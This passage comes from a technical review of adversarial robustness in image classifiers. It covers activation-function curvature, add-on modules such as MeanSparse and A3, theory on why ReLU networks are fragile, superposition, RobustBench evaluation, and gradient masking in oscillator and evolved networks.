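The same range was best with TRADES and with DKL, which changes the loss that compares predictions on clean and attacked images. It was also best on CIFAR-100 and in WRN-28-10, a wider network. However, the tests used WRN-28-10 only with TRADES on CIFAR-10, and used only ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

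Because adversarial training takes a lot of compute, Yu, Su and Zhu trained each setting only once. The exact limits of 4 and 10 and the size of the gain are therefore less certain than the overall shape of the curves, which is based on many neighbouring settings. They also tuned the curvature of their own functions but used the standard versions of the others.

### Curvature and the loss Hessian

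Yu, Su and Zhu explain the upper limit through the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Large entries mean that the loss rises sharply when the weights change slightly, and earlier work associates such sharp minima with worse performance on new data. For one hidden layer and a squared loss, the diagonal entry for a weight w that connects input x to a neuron is

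(v·σ′(z)·x)² + (f − y)·v·σ″(z)·x²,

where σ is now the activation function, v the neuron's outgoing weight, f the network's output and y its target. Suppose x = v = 1, f − y = 0.5 and z = 0, where the slope of z·σ(αz) is 0.5. The entry is then 0.5 for SiLU, 3.75 at a peak curvature of 7 and 10.25 at a peak of 20. In deeper networks, the second derivatives of all later layers contribute too.

A higher peak is also narrower, because the function's slope still rises by a total of 1 from end to end. Fewer neurons fall within the peak, but their entries are larger. Yu, Su and Zhu measured sharpness as the root mean square of the diagonal entries, which gives large entries extra weight, so sharpness should eventually increase with the peak's height. In their measurements, sharpness was lowest between 4 and 10 and rose on both sides.

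The formula does not explain the rise below 4. Yu, Su and Zhu attribute the poor results in that range to functions that are too close to linear, and accuracy on unaltered images also fell there. Their evidence for the mechanism is indirect, because they measured sharpness in networks with standard training. The matching ranges suggest a link, but they do not show that sharpness caused the loss of robustness under adversarial training.

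There is also a reason to doubt that the range is a property of the activation function alone. Every member of the family can be rescaled. For example,

z·σ(αz) = SiLU(αz)/α.

A network with α = 14 can therefore be rewritten exactly as an ordinary SiLU network with larger scales γ in its batch normalisation layers and smaller weights in its last layer. The two networks have the same adversarial examples, although their activation functions have peak curvatures of 7 and 0.5. The rescaling also changes the Hessian. If a neuron's incoming weights are made ten times larger and the activation function compensates, the Hessian's diagonal entries for those weights become a hundred times smaller.

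Curvature must therefore affect robustness by changing the weights that training produces. Batch normalisation normally starts with γ = 1, so pre-activations begin with a standard deviation of about 1, and the best range of curvature may be specific to that scale. A SiLU network that starts with γ = 14 would be a useful control, but Yu, Su and Zhu do not report one.

### How the curvature findings fit together

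The findings of the two curvature studies agree more than their recommendations do. In Singla and colleagues' experiment, α = 10 gives a peak curvature of 5, which is inside the range the other study recommends. This setting had the highest robust test accuracy but also the widest gap between robust training and test accuracy. Low curvature reduces overfitting, but a network that overfits less can still be less robust.

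Singla and colleagues and Yu, Su and Zhu disagree about how much curvature helps. With early stopping, Singla and colleagues' α = 10 network beat ReLU by only 0.33 points, a tenth of the gain that Yu, Su and Zhu report for a similar setting. The attacks and training recipes differed. Each setting was also run only once, so chance may account for part of the difference.

The ImageNet results fit the proposed range poorly. SiLU, with a peak curvature of 0.5, was the best function on ImageNet, and the parametric softplus with α = 10, which peaks at 2.5, was the worst of the smooth ones. Yu, Su and Zhu tested only CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so the best curvature may depend on the dataset, or on whether the training attack takes one step or many.

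Dang and colleagues found that ReLU was usually the best choice. They trained networks with eleven activation functions, three kinds of adversarial examples and two learning-rate schedules, which gave 66 results. Most functions beat ReLU in either robust or ordinary accuracy, but none beat it in both. However, they compared robustness using the FGSM attack, which is too weak to settle differences of a few percentage points.

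### RCR-AF

Before the curvature study, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RCR-AF*, had proposed much the same function for a different reason. RCR-AF is

f(z) = (1/α)·ln(1 + e^(−αz)) + z, with z first clipped to between −γ/α and γ/α.

Without the clipping, this is the parametric softplus written another way. The clipping reduces the network's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Lower complexity gives a tighter bound on the difference between performance on training and test data. With γ fixed, the bound falls steadily as α increases.

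On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with α = 36 had 51.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 49.82% with ReLU and 49.36% with GELU. The α = 36 result is the best of several single runs at different values of α, while the ReLU and GELU results are each the best of three runs. With standard training, accuracy on unaltered images was highest at α = 43 and fell noticeably above α = 50, although the complexity bound kept improving as α increased.

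Yu, Wang and colleagues fixed γ at about 66.7, so increasing α from 5 to 36 both raised the peak curvature from 1.25 to 9 and lowered the output's upper bound from 13.3 to about 1.85. At α = 36, RCR-AF is a bounded ReLU with a rounded corner. The 2026 formula has no clipping and gave a larger gain, so the rounded corner is a more likely cause than the clipping.

### MeanSparse

MeanSparse changes a network after adversarial training, without altering its weights. Amini and colleagues insert an operator before each activation function that removes small variations around a channel's average:

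a → μ if |a − μ| ≤ t·s, and a otherwise,

where μ and s are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the training set. One pass through the training images provides these figures, and the user then picks a threshold t that hardly reduces ordinary accuracy, often about 0.2. If μ = 0.2, s = 0.5 and t = 0.2, every value from 0.1 to 0.3 becomes 0.2. An attack that moves a value from 0.25 to 0.15 has no effect, but one that moves it from 0.29 to 0.31 changes the output from 0.2 to 0.31. The reasoning is that values near the mean are common and so carry little information about the class, but still give an attacker room to work.

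They applied it to some of the most robust networks available at the time. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy rose by 1.6 points to 75.28% on CIFAR-10, by 2.1 points to 44.78% on CIFAR-100, and by 2.6 points to 62.12% on ImageNet. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than 0.1 points in each case.

The operator is flat around the mean, so it blocks gradients there. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masks gradients, so they ran further tests on a ResNet-18 with GELU. With t = 0.2, accuracy rose by 1.3 points under APGD and by 2.9 points under Square, an attack that needs no gradients. The gain under Square suggests that masking doesn't explain all of the improvement.

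They also designed an adaptive attack that discourages changes to the values that the operator would erase. It lowered accuracy from 53.89% under ordinary PGD to 53.56%, still two points above the 51.56% of the original network. But this attack relies on gradients that the operator blocks. A stronger test would treat the operator as the identity in the backward pass, or reuse adversarial examples made on the same network without it. Amini and colleagues report neither test, and part of the gain may disappear under them.

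MeanSparse cannot replace adversarial training. In a ResNet-18 with standard training, MeanSparse with a threshold of 0.35 raised accuracy under APGD from 49.09% to 56.36% at a budget of 1/255, but at 4/255 accuracy was close to zero with or without it.

### Activation Amplification and Attenuation

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, add a small trainable module, A3, near the end of the network. For each image, it works as follows:

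1. Average each channel over all positions, and use a learned matrix to divide the channels into a selected group and the rest.
2. Add up the absolute activations over all channels (s₁) and over the selected ones (s₂), and compute r = ln(1 + s₂)/ln(1 + s₁).
3. Multiply the selected channels by 1 − r and the others by r.

If s₁ = 1,000 and s₂ = 100, then r = 0.67, so the module produces a weakened version by multiplying the selected channels by 0.33 and the others by 0.67. During training, it also produces an amplified version, with factors of 1 + r and 2 − r. One loss penalises the network when the weakened version of an attacked image has a higher error than the amplified version of the clean image. A second loss brings the weakened logits of the clean and attacked images closer together and moves them away from the amplified logits. After training, the network uses only the weakened version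 to make predictions.

With ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, A3 raised a ResNet-18's accuracy by 9.5 points under 20-step PGD (from 49.12% to 58.66%), but by only 3.0 points under AutoAttack (from 44.28% to 47.28%). Across three datasets, two networks and three training methods, the gain under AutoAttack ranged from 0.9 to 4.3 points.

The rescaling itself contributed only 0.56 of the 3.0 points. When Gonçalves and colleagues switched the module off after training, the network still kept 46.72% accuracy under AutoAttack. Under PGD, the rescaling added 7.1 points. The extra losses seem to have trained a somewhat more robust network, while the rescaling seems mainly to have made PGD less effective. The network passed three common checks for gradient masking: more steps lowered its accuracy, larger budgets did too, and Square was weaker than the gradient attacks. Even so, the difference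 between the PGD and AutoAttack results shows that PGD greatly overstated the benefit of the rescaling.

### How large the gains are

The next table compares these gains with those from changing the training method or network size. All figures are accuracy in per cent under AutoAttack, and the last column is in percentage points.

| Change | Network and dataset | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
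| ReLU to RCR-AF | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 49.82 | 51.96 | 2.1 |
| ReLU to RCT-AF (β = 1) | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 51.37 | 54.79 | 3.4 |
| Adding MeanSparse | WRN-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 1.6 |
| Adding MeanSparse | Swin-L, ImageNet | 59.56 | 62.12 | 2.6 |
| Adding A3 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 44.28 | 47.28 | 3.0 |
| Adding A3 | WRN-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 48.18 | 51.62 | 3.4 |
| Plain adversarial training to TRADES | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 44.28 | 46.98 | 2.7 |
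| ResNet-18 to WRN-34-10 | CIFAR-10 | 44.28 | 48.18 | 3.9 |

A better activation function helps about as much as one other improvement, such as switching to TRADES or to a larger network. Removing batch normalisation from mixed adversarial training gave a similar gain of 3.1 points on ImageNet. Changing the activation function also adds much less computation than using a larger network. WRN-34-10 needs twelve times as much computation per image as ResNet-18, while RCT-AF with β = 1 lengthened training by about 18% in a timing test and A3 adds less than 1% to the computation per image.

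The full training recipe matters more than the activation function. A ResNet-18 with ReLU kept 44.28% accuracy under AutoAttack in Gonçalves and colleagues' tests, 49.82% in Yu, Wang and colleagues' tests, and 51.37% when trained with DAJAT. This seven-point spread is about twice the largest CIFAR-10 gain in the table from an activation function or module. The ResNet-18 with A3 was still four points less robust than the plain ReLU network trained with DAJAT.

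Gains from different sources are also not additive. TRADES made WRN-34-10 more robust without A3, but with A3 the network scored slightly higher under plain adversarial training (51.62%) than under TRADES (51.41%). In Xie and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, SiLU's advantage over ReLU shrank from 9.3 points in ResNet-50 to 6.6 in the deeper ResNet-152, and to 4.9 in a deeper and wider network that used larger images. These are the largest gains from an activation function, but they come from PGD tests of networks trained with a one-step attack.

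More data and larger networks explain most of the gap in robust accuracy between these ResNet-18 networks and the strongest ones. Before Amini and colleagues added MeanSparse, WRN-94-16 already had 73.71% robust accuracy, 19 points more than the best RCT-AF network. It is a very large network trained with many artificial images, so the comparison does not separate the effect of size from the effect of data. Nobody appears to have tested whether a peak curvature between 4 and 10 still helps at that scale.

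## What theory says about activation choice under standard training

Better activation functions add a few points of robustness to adversarial training. In principle, a different activation function could also let standard training produce a robust network. Min and Vidal proved this for two-layer networks on one idealised kind of data, where standard training with ReLU provably fails. Real images are very different from that data. In tests on MNIST, their activation function made networks more robust to small changes to the input, but by much less than adversarial training does.

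### Implicit bias

Many settings of a network's weights classify all the training images correctly. Gradient descent reaches some of these much more readily than others, and this tendency is called its implicit bias. Theorists usually study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

Once a ReLU network classifies every training image correctly, it can always reduce the loss further by enlarging its weights. The weights then grow forever, and only their direction settles. According to a theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky, this direction meets the first-order conditions for a minimum of

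½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·g(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training image xᵢ,

where θ contains all the weights and constants, g is the network's score and yᵢ is +1 or −1. Training therefore favours networks that reach a score of 1 with small weights, though not necessarily the smallest possible.

In a linear classifier, the smallest weights also put the decision boundary as far as possible from the data. This is not true of networks with a hidden layer, as *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) shows with a simple example. Suppose there are 100 training images, each with a different pixel at 1 and all others at 0. The first 50 are cats and the rest are dogs. All three networks in the table give every cat a score of +1 and every dog −1. The second and third follow the paper's example. The last column gives the l2 length of the smallest change that brings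 a training image's score to zero.

| Hidden neurons | Total squared weights | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| One per class, ReLU(x₁ + … + x₅₀) and ReLU(x₅₁ + … + x₁₀₀) | 28 | 0.10 |
| One per image, ReLU(xⱼ) | 200 | 0.14 |
| One per image with a threshold, ReLU(2xⱼ − 1) | 447 | 0.50 |

The most robust network needs the largest weights. In the second network, 99 of the 100 neurons have a pre-activation of exactly 0 on any training image, so the slightest brightening switches them on. Brightening all 50 dog pixels by just over 0.02 makes this network classify a cat as a dog. In the third network, a pixel must rise by 0.5 before its neuron responds, but this threshold requires a larger weight and a non-zero constant.

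### Proofs that ReLU networks end up fragile

Vardi and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the training images are nearly orthogonal (their dot products are close to zero). If the images have length 1 and both classes are well represented, a change of length about 1/√m is enough to flip the network's classification of any of the m training images. A wide enough ReLU network could withstand changes of a constant length, independent of m.

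The theorem covers only small training sets. For inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, it allows at most 1,024 training examples, even if they are exactly orthogonal. But in experiments with random points and labels, the same attack direction worked on much larger sets, and varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to new images and to training sets with many similar images. Their data come from k clusters. To generate an image, they pick a cluster j at random and set

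x = μⱼ + noise, with label yⱼ,

where the centres μⱼ have length √d in d dimensions and are nearly orthogonal. The noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of at most 1 in each dimension. Each class contains several clusters, much as "dog" covers many breeds.

They proved two things about two-layer networks on such data. A ReLU network with at least k neurons can classify almost every new image correctly and withstand any change shorter than √d/8. But any network that gradient flow converges to, once it fits the training data, is also accurate on new images and yet fragile. Adding or subtracting a multiple of

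y₁μ₁ + y₂μ₂ + … + y_kμ_k

flips almost every new image, and the required length is only about √(d/k) when both classes have a fair share of the clusters. The same change works on nearly all images and on networks of any width, which fits the observation that adversarial examples often transfer between networks.

The proof compares the trained network with a linear classifier whose weights are the sum above. That classifier responds to all k cluster directions at once, so an attacker can combine small changes along all of them. Under the first-order conditions, each trained neuron's weights are a weighted sum of training images. Frei and colleagues show that every cluster gets a similar total weight in these sums, so the trained network is also sensitive to all k directions. The robust network has one neuron per cluster, each with a threshold, so near any image it responds to only one direction.

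These results rule out the data as the sole cause, because when the clusters are tight, even a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image is robust. But the assumptions are strict. At CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the formal condition allows at most nine clusters, even if the centres are exactly orthogonal and the noise level is only 1/√d.

### Neurons that learn averages or single clusters

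Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, attributed the fragility to what individual neurons learn, and proposed a polynomial ReLU (pReLU) to change it. A neuron with incoming weights w outputs

ReLU(w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹.

With p = 1 this is ordinary ReLU. If x has length 1, the output equals ReLU's output times cosᵖ⁻¹ of the angle between x and w. With p = 3, a unit-length input at 60 degrees to w produces a quarter of ReLU's output.

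When the initial weights are very small, neurons first turn towards certain directions and only later grow. Suppose the cat class has two clusters, centred at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a neuron that supports "cat" points towards (0.8, 0.6). Each cluster pulls the neuron towards its centre with a strength proportional to cosᵖ⁻¹ of the angle between them:

- With p = 1, both clusters pull equally. The combined pull points towards (1, 1), so the neuron turns towards the average of the two clusters.
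- With p = 3, the pulls are in the ratio 0.64 to 0.36. The combined pull is closer to the first cluster than the neuron is, so the neuron turns towards that cluster.
- With p = 2, the pulls are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6. The combined pull points the same way as the neuron, which does not turn.

The sizes of the weights show the same preference. In the 100-image example, separate neurons need total squared weights of 200 with all three activations. Averages need 28 with ReLU, 200 with p = 2 and 1,414 with p = 3.

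Separate neurons alone do not make a network robust, since the second ReLU network in the table had them and was still fragile. The polynomial ReLU also suppresses weak responses without a threshold. When p = 3, a pre-activation of 0.1 becomes 0.001, so many small changes no longer add up to a large one. With one such neuron per image, the smallest successful change in the example is 0.71.

This reasoning does not favour tent activations. In a network with one neuron per cluster, most pre-activations are near zero, where the polynomial ReLU is almost flat. A tent peaks there and has a slope of magnitude 1 on either side, although learned constants could move the peak. JumpReLU is flat near zero, but Erichson and colleagues put it into networks already trained with ReLU, so it could not affect what the neurons learned.

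Finer training labels are another remedy, besides changing the activation function. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved that gradient descent does lead ReLU neurons to learn averages of clusters in this setting. They also proved that if the training labels name the cluster instead of just the class, the same kind of neurons learn single clusters and the network becomes robust. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 networks trained with ten labels withstood l2 PGD better on a two-class task than networks trained with only the two labels. Ten labels are far from sufficient, though, since ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already train with ten and their accuracy under attack still falls to about 0% at the usual perturbation budget.

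### The proof for polynomial ReLU

In 2024, Min and Vidal proved that a network with one polynomial neuron per cluster is robust, but only conjectured that training would find it. They proved the conjecture a year later for p > 2, in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (2025). (A GMM, or Gaussian mixture model, is data made up of Gaussian clusters.)

With orthogonal centres of length 1, the trained network withstands almost any l2 change shorter than √2/2, or about 0.71. No accurate classifier can do better, because the centres are √2 apart and an attacker needs to move an image only half that distance. A ReLU network trained on the same data fails at changes of about 1/√K, where K is the number of clusters, which is 0.1 for 100 clusters.

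The proof needs several assumptions:

- The centres are exactly orthogonal, the clusters are tight, and the training set has equally many images from each cluster.
- The network has two layers and trains with a squared-error loss.
- The initial weights are very small, and each neuron starts clearly closer to one cluster than to the others, or responds to none of its own class's clusters.
- Every cluster has at least one neuron that starts closest to it.

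Random initial weights do not meet the third condition in high dimensions, because a random direction is almost equally far from every centre. In Min and Vidal's experiments, training from random weights still produced the robust network. Large initial weights did not give the same robustness, so robustness depends on the initial weights as well as the activation function.

On data with 20 clusters, a two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer ReLU network, a tanh network and a linear classifier were all fragile. The network with p = 3 was nearly as robust as possible.

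### Polynomial ReLU on real images

Min and Vidal also trained networks with one hidden layer to recognise MNIST digits. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over five runs.

| Attack | ReLU (p = 1) | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 98.0 |
| l∞, budget 0.05 | 51.2 | 84.4 | 89.2 | 91.3 |
| l∞, budget 0.1 | 4.0 | 34.6 | 52.2 | 63.7 |
| l2, budget 1 | 30.1 | 64.0 | 72.6 | 77.5 |
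| l2, budget 2 | 0.7 | 10.1 | 16.5 | 23.9 |

These gains are large and come with no loss of ordinary accuracy, but the perturbation budgets are small. With p = 4, accuracy falls to 63.7% at a third of the usual l∞ budget. Mądry and colleagues' deeper, adversarially trained network kept 88.5% accuracy at the full budget.

The theory does not fully explain these gains. Going from p = 1 to p = 2 helped most, although neurons are not biased towards single clusters at p = 2. In a related test of telling even digits from odd ones, the neurons did not learn individual digits. Min and Vidal suggest that the hidden layer keeps more varied information about the images. They measured this variety but did not prove that it is linked to robustness.

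Gradient masking could account for part of the gains, because a polynomial ReLU has almost no slope near zero. In the 100-image example with p = 3, the gradient at a cat image involves only the cat's pixel. An attack that follows it darkens that pixel until the score is zero and then stops, without producing "dog". A change of just over 0.71 that also brightens a dog pixel would succeed. Random starts help, but Min and Vidal report no transfer or gradient-free attacks, which would show how much masking remains.

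They also tested Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, after merging its 256 classes into ten arbitrary groups. A ReLU network trained on ImageNet turned each photograph into a list of features, and only the small network on top used the polynomial ReLU. Larger values of p again gave higher accuracy and more robustness. If the attack changed only the features, this result is weak evidence of robustness to attacks on the pixels, because the network that computes the features can magnify small pixel changes.

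Even so, the features of pretrained networks may be the most promising place to apply the theory, because they form clearer clusters than pixels do. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses such clusters to build classifiers with robustness certificates.

Averaging pixel clusters is unlikely to fully explain why deep networks are fragile. DeepFool fooled GoogLeNet with changes whose norm averaged 0.0019 of the image's norm. If this ratio were 1/√K, where K is the number of orthogonal clusters, K would be about 277,000, but GoogLeNet's input has only 150,528 dimensions and so cannot contain that many orthogonal clusters. Later layers probably magnify the changes, which a theory of two-layer networks cannot account for.

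### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose superposition as a broader explanation. A network is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions representing different features overlap. The overlap does little harm on ordinary images, where few features are active at once. But an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features, which together produce a large false signal.

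They tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. If all 100 directions have length 1 and are evenly spread, an attacker can shift one feature's pre-activation by up to √(100/20), about 2.24, times the length of the input change. Without superposition, the factor would be 1. ReLU neurons that average clusters are fragile for a similar reason, because many clusters share one direction.

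Gorton and Lewis varied the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was active in the training data. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from the superposition that remained. The way features overlap therefore seems to matter as well as the amount of overlap.

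The evidence from real networks is weaker, because nobody can measure or control superposition in them directly. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's activations using a few features at a time, on ImageNet ResNet-18 networks. The autoencoders worked better on adversarially trained networks, which suggests those networks have less superposition. But they might work better because a robust network uses fewer features, even if neither the robust nor the standard network has more features than dimensions.

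On this account, networks are fragile partly because the architecture has too few dimensions and partly because the features in the data are rarely active together. This suggests that wider networks should be more robust. But too few dimensions cannot be the only cause, because the ReLU networks that Frei and colleagues studied can have far more neurons than clusters and still be fragile. Gorton and Lewis did not compare activation functions.

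### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was confident enough. They then measured how many dimensions the samples filled with the participation ratio,

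(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²,

where the λⱼ are the variances along the samples' principal directions. It equals 1 if all the variation is in one direction and 3,072 if CIFAR-10-sized images vary equally in every direction.

For a standard-trained wide residual network, the ratio was about 3,060. For real photographs of one class, it was about 10, or about 20 by another measure. Salvatore and colleagues call this difference exponential misalignment because volume grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that a set that fills nearly all of image space must pass close to every image, so a small change to an image is enough to move it into the set. This argument resembles the open-space account but concerns the whole network's output instead of single neurons.

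In a comparison of 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack. But even the sets of the most robust networks had far more dimensions than the set of real photographs.

The correlation may partly reflect the sampling method. Random noise already varies in all 3,072 dimensions. If a network is fragile, a tiny change makes it confident about a noise image, so the samples remain almost pure noise and the measured dimension stays near the maximum. A robust network requires larger changes, which make the samples more alike. The 90% confidence threshold adds to this effect, because robust networks are usually only 60% to 70% confident about real test images they classify correctly. High dimension could therefore just as easily result from fragility as cause it.

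Their geometric model also explains only part of the fragility. They calculated the average distance from a random point to a random ellipsoid in image space. The squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. But even the smaller figure means a distance of about 7.1, which is four times the largest l2 change that an l∞ budget of 8/255 allows.

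This account describes the function a network has learned but does not trace it to the architecture, the training or the data. It does make it less likely that the problem comes from training on fixed class labels, because CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, also had a high participation ratio, above 135,000 out of 150,528. The ratio was about as high for a meaningless string of letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

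## Architecture alone and adversarial training on the same tests

On CIFAR-10 with an l∞ budget of 8/255, the best adversarially trained networks keep about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the accuracy of ordinary networks with standard training falls to 0%. No architecture proposed as a replacement for adversarial training has matched that 74% in an equally strong test. The closest is a network of oscillating neurons with a reported accuracy of 76.63%, but a simple transfer attack lowers this to 70.59%, and nobody appears to have published an attack designed for this network.

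### The leading networks on RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks published networks by robust accuracy, measured mainly with AutoAttack. The top CIFAR-10 network is a very large wide residual network, WRN-94-16, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy without an attack. The top ImageNet network, at a budget of 4/255, is Swin-L, a large transformer, with 59.68% robust accuracy and 78.62% accuracy without an attack. The two standard-trained networks in the ranking, a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, both have 0.00% robust accuracy.

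Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the WRN-94-16. They used 300 million artificial images, 6,000 times the number of photographs in CIFAR-10's training set, and needed more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Their standard recipe attacks each batch with ten steps of PGD, which they say makes a training step nine times as expensive as an ordinary one. (Counting passes would give eleven, but an attack step is cheaper because it needs no gradients for the weights.)

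They also studied how much further this approach could go. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial images and fitted the loss with

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of images, and B and E depend on how realistic the images are. As N and D grow, the first two terms vanish and E remains, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. In a small experiment, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly a tenth of the images had changed so much that the original label no longer fitted. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the WRN-94-16 needed. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore called for more efficient training and better architectures.

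This is a good reason to keep working on architecture, but redesigns have so far improved the top-ranked results only slightly. RaWideResNet, a modified wide residual network, raised the record from 70.69% to 71.07%.

In *VanillaBench*, a study of 186 networks from RobustBench, Bunzel (2026) reports a different CIFAR-10 leader: the WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse, the operator that removes small variations before each activation function, at 75.28%. RobustBench's own list of downloadable networks gives it 73.10%, slightly less than the same network without MeanSparse. The likely reason is that RobustBench aims to report the best known estimate of robust accuracy, which a stronger attack can push below the AutoAttack result. In all six pairs on the list, the network with MeanSparse scores lower than the original, by 0.3 to 2.1 points. This suggests that the gains under AutoAttack came largely from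 gradient masking. It doesn't show that MeanSparse does harm, since testers may have used the stronger attack only on the modified networks.

### RobustBench's entry rules

RobustBench accepts a defence only if it meets three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the pixels are generally not zero. This rules out activation functions that round to a few levels.
- It gives the same output every time for the same image. This rules out networks that choose winning neurons at random.
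- It runs no optimisation loop when it classifies. This rules out defences that repeatedly adjust an image before labelling it.

Croce and colleagues introduced these rules because defences that break them often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. They exempt defences with provable guarantees.

A network can follow all three rules and still mask its gradients. The k-winners-take-all networks are deterministic, have non-zero gradients and run no optimisation, yet an attack designed for them lowered their accuracy much more than AutoAttack did. RobustBench therefore also invites results from adaptive attacks.

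### How a network can fool AutoAttack

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) used ordinary components to build a defence that fools AutoAttack. They put a small denoising network in front of an already trained classifier and adversarially trained only the denoiser, for at most one pass through the data with a tiny learning rate. The combined network kept the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images and lost only a few points of accuracy under 50 steps of PGD with five restarts. But when they used an approximation in the backward pass, the attack succeeded nearly every time.

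This much gradient masking is surprising, because the denoiser contains no rounding or jumps and has a shortcut connection, which normally helps gradients pass.

The Square attack uses no gradients and could partly overcome the masking. Boytsov and colleagues blocked it by combining three such networks and picking one at random for each query. Square keeps a change to the image only if it helps the attack, and the random choice makes it hard to tell whether a change helped. With adversarially trained classifiers behind the denoisers, the ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, 17 points more than RobustBench's leader, but 18.2% under an adaptive attack.

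When AutoAttack detects randomness in a network, it warns the user and recommends a version designed for such networks. That version runs only gradient attacks, so it can also fail against a network that combines randomness with gradient masking.

Faulty attack code can also make a network look robust. AttackBench, a 2024 comparison of more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks, found that only a few consistently did best. Programming problems kept many of the others from finding better adversarial examples. A low success rate from a single library is therefore weak evidence of robustness, even when the attack itself is strong.

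### Evolved convolutional networks

Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, searched for robust architectures by artificial evolution. They started from a known network, NSGA-Net, and mutated its layers and connections. Each of the five runs evaluated 400 candidates, all with standard training, and scored them by

F = 17·C·A / (C + 16·A),

where C is accuracy on unaltered images and A is the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under FGSM with a budget of 8/255.

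Valentim and colleagues chose FGSM partly because they expected a stronger attack to reduce almost every candidate's accuracy to near zero, leaving the evolutionary search no basis for choosing between them. But a search that rewards accuracy under FGSM also rewards networks that resist FGSM but not stronger attacks. After longer training, the winner was 93.47% accurate and kept 47.88% of its correct answers under FGSM, compared with 39.73% for NSGA-Net. Under 20 steps of PGD, it kept 0.13%. Valentim and colleagues say that it would be misleading to call the network robust.

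The evolved network showed no advantage after adversarial training at this budget either. It kept 40.40% of its correct answers under AutoAttack, while NSGA-Net kept 47.13%. As shares of all test images, which is how robust accuracy is measured elsewhere, these are about 34% and 40%. Valentim and colleagues suggest that the evolved network, which has eight times as many parameters, needed its own training recipe. That is possible, but they have not yet shown it.

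### Networks of oscillators

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, make a much stronger claim. They replace ordinary neurons with oscillators, each of which is an arrow of length 1. In their best network the arrows are two-dimensional, so each one points somewhere on a circle. A layer updates every arrow x three times:

x ← (x + Δ)/‖x + Δ‖, where Δ = Ωx + P(y + Σ J·x′).

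Here y is the input from the image, the sum is the pull of neighbouring arrows x′ through learned weights J, Ω makes the arrow rotate, and P removes the part of the pull that points along x. If an attacker disturbs a few arrows, their neighbours are meant to pull them back. Before learning the labels, the network also learns to predict the features of one altered copy of an image from those of another.

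With this pretraining, the network was 86.81% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 76.63% accurate under AutoAttack. This was the version of AutoAttack for randomised networks, used because the network's arrows start in random directions. Without the pretraining, its accuracy under attack was 64.98%. A ResNet-50 with the same pretraining was 0.17% accurate under attack, so the oscillators are essential to the result.

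The transfer test gives reason to doubt these figures. PGD examples made on a separate ResNet-50 reduced the pretrained network's accuracy to 70.59%, six points lower than the white-box attack did. Transferred examples were also more effective with an l2 budget of 0.5, leaving accuracy at 78.52%, compared with 82.11% under white-box PGD. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower accuracy further. They find the Square result reassuring because Square left accuracy at 81.81%, making it weaker than the gradient attacks. But randomness can weaken Square, as Boytsov and colleagues' ensemble showed.

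The 16-point loss to transferred examples is also large. Rozsa and Boult's adversarially trained WRN-28-10, about as accurate on unaltered images, lost less than one point to PGD examples made on an ordinary network. The two tests used different source networks, so they are only roughly comparable.

Pretraining also helped much less under the transfer attack, raising accuracy by 3.5 points compared with 11.7 under the white-box attack. The improvement on unaltered images was about half as large as the 3.5-point gain.

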